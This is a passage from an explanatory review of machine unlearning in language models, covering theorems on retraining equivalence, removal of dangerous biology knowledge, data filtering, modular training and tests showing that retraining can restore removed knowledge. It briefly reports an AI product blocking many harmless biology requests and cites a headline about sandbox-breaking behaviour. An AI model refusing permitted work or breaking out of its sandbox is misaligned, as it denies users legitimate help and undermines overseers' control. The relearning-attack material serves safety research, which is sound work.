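In both cases, the removal method receives the same boundary, −9.5, and the same item to delete, so it must treat both cases alike, although the correct answers are 9.5 apart. Choosing at random between −9.5 and 0 does not help, because half of the results would be boundaries that retraining would never produce, whichever dataset the model had trained on.

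Radić and colleagues find similar pairs of datasets for several other learners, including the support vector machine, a common classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Deleting a single example can require such different results that no fixed value of ε works for all datasets.

They also calculate how much information a model would have to keep. Here the learner simply puts its boundary at the lowest B item. Let N be the number of possible positions on the line, n the number of training items, and m the largest number of items that a request may delete, with n at least twice m. They divide the line into n equal stretches and place one item at random in each. The boundary reveals where one item lies among the N/n positions in its stretch:

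information kept by ordinary learning = log₂(N/n) bits

If a request deletes the lowest B item, the boundary moves to the next one. If it deletes the lowest two, the boundary moves to the one after that, and so on. To handle every request of up to m items, the model needs to know the positions of m further items:

information needed for deletion ≥ m · log₂(N/n) bits

This bound applies to a method that always finds the right boundary. If the method is allowed a few errors, the bound is somewhat lower but still grows in proportion to m. With about a million positions and 1,000 training items, N/n is about 1,000, so ordinary learning keeps about 10 bits. Supporting requests of up to 100 deletions takes about 1,000 bits. The extra bits record the positions of individual training items. So to support deletion later, a model that has learned a simple rule must also store exemplars, which it does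 not need for classification.

The theorem is about guarantees that cover every possible dataset and request, so it doesn't rule out success in particular cases. For example, if the deleted B item had been at 5 instead of −9, the boundary would have stayed where it was. Large neural networks also store far more about their training data than a single boundary. Radić and colleagues leave open whether a removal method could use what networks already memorize.

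### The order of training

Training language models in stages creates a further problem. Developers might first train a model on general text, then on following instructions, and then on refusing dangerous requests. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same removal method can have different effects on models that saw the same data in a different order.

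They study methods that use only the gradients of the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the error on the forget set. With the squared error used in their theorem, each step pushes a prediction further from the correct answer, by an amount proportional to its current distance. Two models that start with slightly different predictions therefore move apart. In the simplest case, if each step increases the error by a fraction r,

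difference after t steps = (1 + r)^t · difference at the start

If the difference between the two models grows by 10% per step (r = 0.1), it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Eventually the two models are too far apart for any reference model to be close to both.

The proof assumes linear regression with more weights than training examples, training in two stages, and a removal method that is not given the order of the stages. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training, or have a formal guarantee that relies on more information. One could also object to the theorem on the grounds that models trained in different orders should have different reference models, each retrained in the same order as the original.

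Their experiments avoid this objection. They fine-tuned five language models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets stayed in the same order. Without the refusals, the four versions of each model would have had the same training, so they should share one reference model.

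Yu and colleagues then used three methods to remove the refusals, and the four versions soon diverged. In the two largest models, the effect on math accuracy differed by 20 percentage points or more depending on the order of training. Removal was slowest when the refusals had come last, in all but one combination of model and method. The experiments show that the methods can't reliably reach the reference model whatever the order of training, but they weren't designed to find out which version came closest to it.

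Training order also affected whether removal spread to other wordings. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two versions of each unsafe answer and used gradient ascent to remove one of them. With four of the six training orders, only the targeted version became less likely, but with the other two, both did. The same method can therefore act more like untraining or more like concept unlearning, depending on the order in which the model was trained.

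### Is approximate removal enough?

One reply to these results is that developers don't need to match a retrained model. Retraining a leading language model may be unaffordable, and the original data may be gone. If the complaint is that the model reproduces a letter, it may be enough to stop it from doing so. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept that retraining is often impractical, but argue that developers should then describe their aim as preventing disclosure, not as unlearning. They also argue that developers who have no retrained model available should explain why another comparison is a good substitute.

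A developer who still has the retain set can also prove approximate removal. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that fine-tune a model on the retain set while adding random noise. The noise masks the deleted examples' remaining influence, so the resulting model can meet the (ε, δ) definition without full retraining. Radić and colleagues' theorem does not apply because these methods have access to the retain set as well as the model and the forget set.

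The practical reply is convincing when the harm is that the model recites its training data, but less so when someone withdraws consent to the use of their data. Leaving some influence behind may matter little for a typical example, since the original model is already close to one trained without it. It matters more for unusual examples, because the model couldn't have learned the same things from the rest of the data. Someone with a rare disease therefore has more reason than most patients to ask for proof that a hospital's model no longer depends on their record.

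## What does it take to remove a body of dangerous knowledge?

Concept unlearning means removing a body of knowledge from a model, for example so that it is no help in making a biological weapon. Unlike a hospital deleting a patient's data, the developer has no list of records to delete. The relevant knowledge comes from thousands of papers, textbooks and web pages, most of them harmless in themselves, and some of it may not be in any single document.

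### A list of documents does not define a topic

Developers usually give a removal method a forget set of typical documents. If they collect fifty papers on influenza, the topic to remove could be influenza, airborne viruses, or viruses in general. A model trained without any influenza research would be very different from one trained without any virology. In their definition of concept unlearning, Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a forget set containing only some examples of a concept doesn't determine which concept the developer has in mind. The method has to infer how far to generalize, as people do after seeing a few members of a new category.

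Developers often don't know which training documents gave a model an ability, so the forget set may consist of texts the model never saw. For very general abilities, there may be no sensible set of documents to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of detecting edges, which an image model can learn from many kinds of pictures. Planning experiments may be another such ability. It would help someone make a biological weapon, but it also helps with nearly all other work in biology.

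### Facts that follow from other facts

Even if developers can say exactly which fact they want to remove, the model may retain other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that no longer states that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still states that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone who asks about Xavier can work out the removed fact. Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from the remaining facts with a given set of rules.

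In this example, the developer can block the deduction by removing either of the other two facts. Wu and colleagues therefore look for minimal sets, which contain just enough facts to block every route to the target. They score a removal method on two measures:

recall = share of a minimal set that the method removed

accuracy = share of the facts outside that set that the model still gets right

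If there are several minimal sets, they use the one that the method came closest to removing completely.

Researchers fine-tuned four language models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with four methods. Removing a fact deeply means also removing enough related facts that it can't be deduced from the rest, which could mean removing more than ten facts. A minimal set contains just enough facts to achieve this, and recall is the share of such a set that a method removes. Gradient ascent removed the target fact alone without much damage, but no method averaged 80 per cent on both recall and the share of other facts kept in any of the models. When gradient ascent reached a recall of at least 80 per cent, the models kept only 62 to 77 per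 cent of the other facts. Even 80 per cent recall is not enough, because the target can still be deduced unless the method removes every fact in at least one minimal set.

The damage was greatest close to the target. In the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved over 80 per cent of the biographical facts at this level of recall, but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships.

A family tree is an easy case because the researchers wrote the facts and the rules themselves. Nobody has a complete list of the rules that connect facts in biology. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tries to work without such a list by using a second language model to judge whether an apparently erased fact can still be inferred from related facts that the first model retains.

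### Facts that no document states

Wu and colleagues imagine a person combining facts that the model has revealed. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) found in *Connecting the Dots* that training can also combine separate facts. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about how far "City 50337" and four other unnamed places were from known cities. No statement named the hidden city or mentioned a known city within 2,000 kilometres of it, but together the distances implied that City 50337 was Paris.

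When the researchers asked ten models trained this way which cities the labels stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. The models could also use what they had inferred. When choosing between local foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57 per cent.

The models probably inferred the locations during training, rather than recalling the distances and combining them when asked. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the context of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and had it answer without reasoning step by step, it essentially failed. The inferred location therefore looks like a stored abstraction, unlike the temporary echo in Hintzman's memory model.

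This is a problem for any method that removes knowledge document by document. Each distance is harmless on its own, so a filter is unlikely to flag it. Deleting one distance also changes almost nothing, because the others still imply the same location.

Treutlein and colleagues note that their training data was unusually helpful because every statement bore on a hidden fact. The models were also unreliable on harder tasks, and the researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to be dangerous. That judgement was about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it offers little reassurance about the much stronger models of 2026. GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models.

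### Pushing the answers away

The simplest removal methods lower the probability that the model assigns to the texts in the forget set. Gradient ascent pushes down the logarithm of each text's probability just as hard when that probability is already low, so it can keep damaging the model long after the model has stopped producing the text.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, has a built-in brake. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its loss as

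NPO loss = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β · log r)

where r is the probability of a forget-set text in the current model divided by its probability in the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the brake. From this formula, we can calculate how hard NPO pushes compared with gradient ascent:

relative push = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. With β at 0.1, the value Wu and colleagues used, NPO's push has fallen to 18 per cent of its initial strength by the time the text is 10 billion times less likely. A 50-token passage becomes that unlikely when the probability of each token falls by only a little over a third.

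Both methods act on particular wordings, so they suit a model that has stored those wordings. But lowering the probability of one wording raises the probability of others, which may include paraphrases. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which models no longer produced the target text after gradient ascent or NPO but still expressed the same knowledge in other words. Removal can also spread further than the developer intended. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a report that a model trained to unlearn the steps for theft may also lose instructions for making a bomb, perhaps because both are harmful answers. That spread is welcome, but Wu and colleagues' work on family relationships shows that removal can also destroy harmless facts.

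### Scrambling what dangerous texts have in common

To compare methods for removing dangerous knowledge, researchers need a test that is not itself dangerous. The usual choice is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions about harmless facts closely related to the hazardous ones, so a model that gets them wrong presumably lacks the hazardous facts too.

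O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. The remaining questions still test knowledge of facts, not the practical ability to make anything.

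A method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, does not target particular wordings. It changes the model's internal activity when the model reads a dangerous text:

RMU loss = average over forget-set texts of Σ ‖h(t) − c · u‖²

For each token t, h(t) is the list of numbers that represents it at a chosen layer, u is a random direction and c sets how far to push h(t) in that direction. Lowering this loss moves the representation of every token in a dangerous text towards the same meaningless point, so later layers have little usable information. Researchers usually add a second term that protects the model's performance on a retain set.

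RMU relies on dangerous texts producing similar internal activity. If they do, it can also disrupt the model's processing of dangerous texts that nobody listed, as concept unlearning requires. But harmless texts may share some of that activity, so RMU may disrupt the model's processing of them too. Xiao and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, using a cleaned-up set of the WMDP biology questions and MMLU, a general test of school and university subjects. Random guessing scores about 25 per cent on both.

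| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 45.5% |
| RMU with CIR | 27.9% | 63.7% |

RMU brought the biology score down almost to chance, but the model also lost about half of its lead over guessing on general knowledge. The last row adds a technique called CIR, which blocks changes along the directions that account for most of the variation in the model's internal activity. Texts on many subjects share these directions, so leaving them unchanged preserves most of the general knowledge. Removing the topic therefore doesn't require the large loss in the second row. But MMLU covers 57 subjects, so its average can hide severe damage to one of them, such as virology.

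None of this shows that the facts are gone from the weights. In *SoK*, a review of 187 works, Zhang and colleagues warn that forgetting is often shallow, meaning small changes to the weights can bring the knowledge back.

### Keeping the texts out of training

A developer who filters the training data doesn't have to find the knowledge in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built a filter with two stages. The first stage checked each document for key terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on topics close to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the main training data, were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checked the rest and rejected those it classified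 as being about the target topics. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that the keywords flagged, about one in twelve, without using the classifier. A second version used the classifier in the last stage of training, where the keywords flagged 9.4 per cent of all documents and the classifier rejected 5.0 per cent of the total. If the classifier was right, nearly half of what the strict filter removed at that stage was harmless.

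The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they beat chance but did worse than an unfiltered model. Filtering also withstood later retraining far better than the methods applied to finished models. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability, including on school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genomics out of that comparison because those subjects overlap too much with the WMDP questions. Those are also the harmless subjects that filtering would be most likely to damage, so the results give little evidence of how much less useful a filtered model would be to a virology student.

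Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried a gentler filter at Anthropic. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their classifier gave each document a score for harmfulness, and they removed documents above a threshold. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on harmless tests. The model therefore kept two-thirds of its lead over random guessing:

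(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

Stricter thresholds mainly damaged the model's knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology. The experiment also showed how hard it is to say what counts as harmful. A large language model given written instructions was the most accurate classifier on artificial examples written to be clearly harmful or harmless. But when Chen and colleagues used it to double-check the documents that their main classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filtering. They suspect that real documents are too different from the artificial ones, and that harm is hard to define in a short set of instructions.

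Filtering relies on the knowledge coming from a fairly small number of recognizable documents. O'Brien and colleagues think this explains why filtering works for specialist science but not for every kind of bad behaviour. In earlier work, other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. A model doesn't need precise facts to be abusive, so it can pick up the tendency from many sources. But a particular laboratory finding may appear in only a few papers, so removing them can keep the model from learning it, as long as the rest of the data doesn't imply it.

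O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the knowledge with falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the 24,453 papers to include errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the biology test. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess the answers more easily.

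### Giving the knowledge its own weights

Filtering produces one model for everyone, so vaccine researchers lose access to the dangerous knowledge too. It also requires accurate labels for an enormous number of documents. A different approach is to train on the dangerous documents but control which weights learn from them. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a general method for this, in which the developer chooses which parts of the network each piece of data can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed the method for dangerous knowledge in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They were concerned that labelling is expensive, and that as models learn more from less data, even a few mislabelled documents could teach them something dangerous.

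*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, reports the largest experiments so far. Its method, GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general weights and the virology neurons to predict the text. Training then updates the virology neurons to reduce the error, but updates the general weights less often or not at all. Deleting the virology neurons after training should therefore remove the model's knowledge of virology. With four subjects, the developer can switch each one on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

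The researchers tested an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized computer code. Each subject made up about 0.25 per cent of the training data. Deleting a module removed the subject nearly as well as filtering it out of the training data, and performance on general text hardly changed. The method continued to match filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

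GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the whole model then learns from them. GRAM leaves every module switched on for unlabelled text, but the virology module learned much more from unlabelled virology than the unrelated modules did. However, the labels in this test were removed at random. Real labelling mistakes would probably cluster on borderline documents, which matter most.

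The method assumes that specialist knowledge can be kept separate while still drawing on general knowledge. Deletion will not remove what the model can work out from general knowledge alone. Consistent with this, Roland and colleagues found that larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model of the same size on the deleted subject, but still predicted it better than smaller models did. They measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could do anything useful with what they knew. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also raises the possibility that some dangerous abilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

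Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate an existing one's answers, can also help with removal. The developer first suppresses the dangerous knowledge in one model, then trains a network with fresh weights to imitate it. Suppression may leave the knowledge hidden in the old weights, but the new network doesn't inherit them and is trained only on answers in which the knowledge no longer appears. Lee and colleagues tried this in 2025, though only on models with up to 500 million parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as similar to those from filtering. The method takes far more compute than editing the old network, because the new one needs its own training run. The new network could also, in principle, still infer a hidden fact from many harmless answers, as GPT-3.5 inferred that an unnamed city was Paris from its distances to other cities.

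### Supplying the facts again

Shumailov and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a language model can provide harmful information it lacks if a user puts that information in the context. Triantafillou and colleagues cite that paper, and one by Cooper and colleagues from the same year, on the limits of controlling what a model can do by removing knowledge after training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, based on the summaries of biology papers, that an expert could answer from memory and anyone could answer with the summary at hand. Filtered models did well when given the summary. Filtering had removed the facts, but the models could still find the answer in a scientific text, much like Merullo and colleagues' edited model.

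Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity much as RMU does, made the models worse at answering even when they were given the summary. It interferes with how a model processes the subject, wherever the facts come from, so it would presumably also hinder someone who wanted help with a harmless paper in the field. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining circuit breaking with filtering defended against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but still failed against some.

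How much this matters depends on what people can find without the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model needs a search engine to find a dangerous fact, the user could have searched for it directly. This is reassuring for isolated facts, but less so for a task that requires understanding and combining twenty papers, since a capable model could do much of that work. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of online posts, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

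A filtered model's ability to use facts it is given can be an advantage when the developer controls the service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could offer everyone a filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

### What developers do now

In November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its strongest public model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that they are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. Anthropic therefore restricts access to the knowledge instead of removing it from the public version.

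Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. In its post on GRAM, it writes that these protections "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model" and that a determined attacker may get past them. It adds that none of its production models use GRAM, and that perhaps none ever will.

Some knowledge may be missing from current models because developers filtered their training data. By 2025, several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned doing so, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a commercial model's harmlessness comes from missing knowledge and how much from refusals and screening.

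Screening also blocks harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made an earlier version, Fable 5, block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. The model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If so, many of the blocked requests had posed little danger.

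Anthropic could correct this without retraining the underlying model. If it had filtered too much biology out of the training data, it would have had to teach the model the missing biology. Adjustable safeguards are reasonable for a company that keeps the weights on its own computers. They offer little protection once anyone can download the weights, because users can then run the model without the screening and train it further. For open-weight models, removal is useful only if it survives that further training.

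## Does fast relearning show that the knowledge was still there?

Removed knowledge often returns after a little further training. If a model quickly relearns something that originally took a long time to learn, perhaps it never lost it. Psychologists have drawn this inference about people since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the savings method.

Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited for anything from twenty minutes to a month, and then timed himself learning the same lists again:

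savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

After a month he still saved about a fifth of the original time. Someone who can't recall a single syllable may still relearn the list faster than they first learned it, so savings can reveal a memory that a recall test misses. But people who have memorized many lists may relearn one faster simply because they have become better at memorizing. To rule this out, the experimenter has to compare relearning the old list with learning a new list of the same kind.

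Memory researchers distinguish a memory that no longer exists from one that the learner can't currently reach. *Engram neurons* describes mice that recovered apparently lost memories when researchers artificially stimulated the brain cells involved. *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure* reports molecular evidence that sea slugs can also forget something without losing the memory. A developer who has applied an unlearning method to a network wants to know whether the knowledge is gone or the network just can't currently reach it.

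### Recovery without retraining

Savings concern the items that someone relearns. More strangely, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported in 1986 that retraining a damaged network on some of the associations it had known also made it better at others that they had left out.

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a network 100 associations, each linking one random string of ten 0s and 1s to another. They then taught it five new associations, which interfered with the old ones, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in retraining, performance on the other 50 improved almost as much as on the retrained 50. This happened even when they retrained the network on only 10. Because the strings were random, the retrained associations contained no information about the others.

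Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that the network uses many of the same weights for every association. The new learning shifts those weights, and retraining on any old association pushes them part of the way back. How much retraining on one association helps another depends on the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

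For random strings of 0s and 1s in a network without hidden units, this cosine averages 0.25. Each of the 50 retrained associations therefore gets its own full push and a quarter of a push from each of the other 49, while an association left out of the retraining gets 50 quarter pushes:

(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 12.5 / 13.25 ≈ 0.94

At the start of retraining, an association left out of the retraining set improves about 94 per cent as fast as one included in it. If only 10 associations are retrained, the rate is still 77 per cent. The benefit to the omitted associations shrinks as retraining continues.

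### Free-lunch learning with two weights

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that some of this recovery can last. The idea is easiest to see in a network with only two weights, which multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results. Suppose it has learned two items:

item A: inputs 0.6 and 0.8, correct output 7

item B: inputs 1 and 0, correct output 5

The pairs of weights that give the right output for A form a straight line on a graph. The pairs that work for B form another line. The lines cross at (5, 5), the only pair that works for both. Forgetting moves the weights away from this point in a random direction. Relearning B then moves them to the nearest point on B's line, which in this example means resetting the first weight to 5. The table shows the effect on A for four equally likely directions of forgetting.

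| Weights after forgetting | Squared error on A | Weights after relearning B | Squared error on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 1.96 | (5, 6) | 0.64 |
| (4, 4) | 1.96 | (5, 4) | 0.64 |
| (6, 4) | 0.04 | (5, 4) | 0.64 |
| (4, 6) | 0.04 | (5, 6) | 0.64 |
| Average | 1.00 | | 0.64 |

In the last two cases, the errors in the two weights had almost cancelled out for A, so correcting only one makes A worse. But the gains in the other cases are larger, so A improves on average. If forgetting can go in any direction, relearning B helps A about 61 per cent of the time for this pair of items. Stone and Jupp give an average of 68 per cent over random pairs.

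With more weights, some improvement becomes almost certain, but its size depends on how many weights the network has to spare. For random items,

average share of the error removed = number of items relearned / number of weights

If a network has 100 weights and has learned 100 items, relearning 90 of them removes 90 per cent of the error on the other 10. With 1,000 weights, relearning the same 90 removes only 9 per cent. These figures come from a formula for simple linear networks, so they can't predict how much a language model will recover. But they show that if one network recovers less than another, that is poor evidence that it has lost more knowledge.

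Recovery also depends on how the network forgot. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, considered forgetting that shrinks every weight by the same proportion. After this kind of forgetting, relearning some items worsens performance on the others on average, yet scaling all the weights back up would restore everything the network lost. A relearning test that finds no recovery therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

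Stone, with Hunkin and Hornby, had already looked for the effect in people in 2001. Their participants learned where the letters were on a scrambled keyboard, forgot some of the positions, and then relearned a subset. They also got better at the positions they had not relearned, and the improvement was larger than in a control condition with new material. But the evidence from people is less consistent than the mathematics. Other studies have not found the effect, and seeing part of a memorized list can sometimes make the rest harder to recall.

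### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a similar design to test unlearning. They started with a strict definition of removal. A model that learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 would have learned 1949 instead if that had been the true date. Removal is complete only if the weights after unlearning would not differ predictably between these two cases.

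Nobody can check this directly for a real model, so Deeb and Roger used retraining as an approximate check. They divided a set of facts into five groups and applied an unlearning method to all five. They then retrained the model on 628 questions from four of the groups and tested it on 157 from the fifth.

The groups have to be independent, meaning that the facts in four of them don't help the model work out the facts in the fifth. Otherwise, retraining on the four might teach the model the fifth group's answers again, as it could with the connected family relationships used to test deep unlearning. Deeb and Roger therefore used the dates of separate historical events, exam subjects with little in common, and a version of the WMDP questions with fewer overlaps.

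They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, including RMU and a form of gradient ascent, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, as long as it had done little damage to other knowledge. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the material to be kept to 25 per cent, retraining still brought back much of what RMU was meant to remove.

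Two control experiments make this result more convincing. One used randomly generated birthdays that were new to the model. After retraining on some of them, its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. Retraining on some independent facts therefore teaches the model little about the rest.

The other control used birthdays that were certainly still in the weights. Deeb and Roger taught them to a model by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, but after retraining on some of the birthdays, the model got 83 per cent of the others right. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, at least when it is hidden in this way.

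When the model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35 per cent. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to undo. Many researchers test unlearning on invented facts. If Deeb and Roger are right, those researchers may overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from the original training.

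### Fact, skill or form of answer?

A model may relearn a fact quickly because of general skill rather than a surviving memory. A model that knows a lot of biology can probably learn a biological fact faster than a model that knows none, even if it has never seen the fact before. Relearning time alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either, because some methods deliberately slow further training without necessarily removing anything.

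Deeb and Roger largely avoid this problem by testing the model on facts that were not in the retraining data. Skill doesn't help with a random birthday, but it might help a little with the date of a real event, because some knowledge of history is often enough to rule out a few of the possible years.

Retraining might also restore the format of an answer, such as choosing one of four letters. If unlearning has made a model reply to every multiple-choice question with nonsense, a little retraining could raise its score from zero to 25 per cent just by getting it to guess a letter.

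Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that form matters more than topic in relearning. They took a model fine-tuned on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and applied unlearning to everything about ten of them. They tested whether the model could still give these authors' full names when told, for example, where and when each was born.

One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and included their names. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the same authors restored none of the forgotten names, even with many retraining steps. Retraining on questions about different authors restored forgotten names after only a few steps, although those names did not appear in the questions or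 answers.

The wording of the answers seems to explain this. Nearly all of them began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed this phrase more than the name that followed. Retraining on other authors restored the phrase, and the forgotten names returned with it. Yoon and colleagues also found that questions of the same form produced gradients much more like those of the forgotten questions. The cosine between gradients, which measures this similarity, also determines recovery in Hinton and Plaut's networks.

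Questions about an author born in Taipei don't reveal that an author born in Kuwait City in 1956 is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The name must therefore still have been in the weights, along with the form of the answer, and the familiar wording let the model retrieve it.

An earlier benchmark paper, BLUR, concluded that recovery depends mainly on how closely the retraining data matches the removed topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that its retraining sets differed in size, so the model got more training steps on some than on others. When they gave every set the same number of steps and compared the highest recovery reached, most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared. On questions about *Harry Potter*, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

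Yoon and colleagues then paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning them, so the method could no longer succeed mainly by suppressing one stock phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on same-form questions brought back no names. The model's answers about the other authors also stayed closer to the correct ones, with a similarity of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 after unlearning without paraphrases. Varying the wording in the forget set can apparently fix much of the problem for invented authors, though facts from original training may be harder to remove.

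### Methods that resist relearning

Other researchers have tried to change where in the model's internal activity unlearning acts. This activity varies much more along some directions than others. Xiao and colleagues found that standard methods mostly change the high-variance directions, which many texts share, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. Their approximate formula is

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

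where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 95 per cent of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore focuses on the low-variance directions. It works best when combined with two techniques from 2025: CIR, which blocks changes along the main directions, and MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain parts of the network away from their original values. The table shows results on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, using Deeb and Roger's design, and on the general knowledge test MMLU.

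| Method | Cybersecurity, before retraining | Cybersecurity, after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Retraining recovered nearly all the lost accuracy after RMU, but less than 6 percentage points after the best combination, which barely reduced general knowledge. For a developer who wants to release a model's weights, this is real progress, even if some of the knowledge is still there.

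MCU's low recovery is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger's test relies on an effect like free-lunch learning, in which retraining on some facts reverses changes that also affect others. MCU makes its changes along directions that texts share less, so retraining on one fact does less to restore another. Deeb and Roger warned that if each fact were hidden in a separate part of the network, their test might detect none of them even if all remained. The low recovery could mean that MCU removed the facts, or that it left them hidden in more separate parts of the network.

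The result also depends on how thoroughly researchers try to recover the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a 2024 method designed to withstand further training. After trying a wider range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by retraining the original model.

### Retraining a model that never had the knowledge

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate measures how close retraining brings the unlearned model to the original. To find out how much of the recovery comes from surviving knowledge, researchers also need to give the same retraining to a model that was trained without the removed material, then test both models on the same facts.

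Suppose that after retraining, the original model gets 60 per cent of the test questions right, the unlearned model 53 per cent and the reference model 31 per cent. The recovery rate is 53/60, or 88 per cent. But the reference model got 31 per cent right without ever having had the knowledge, so a better estimate of how much survived is

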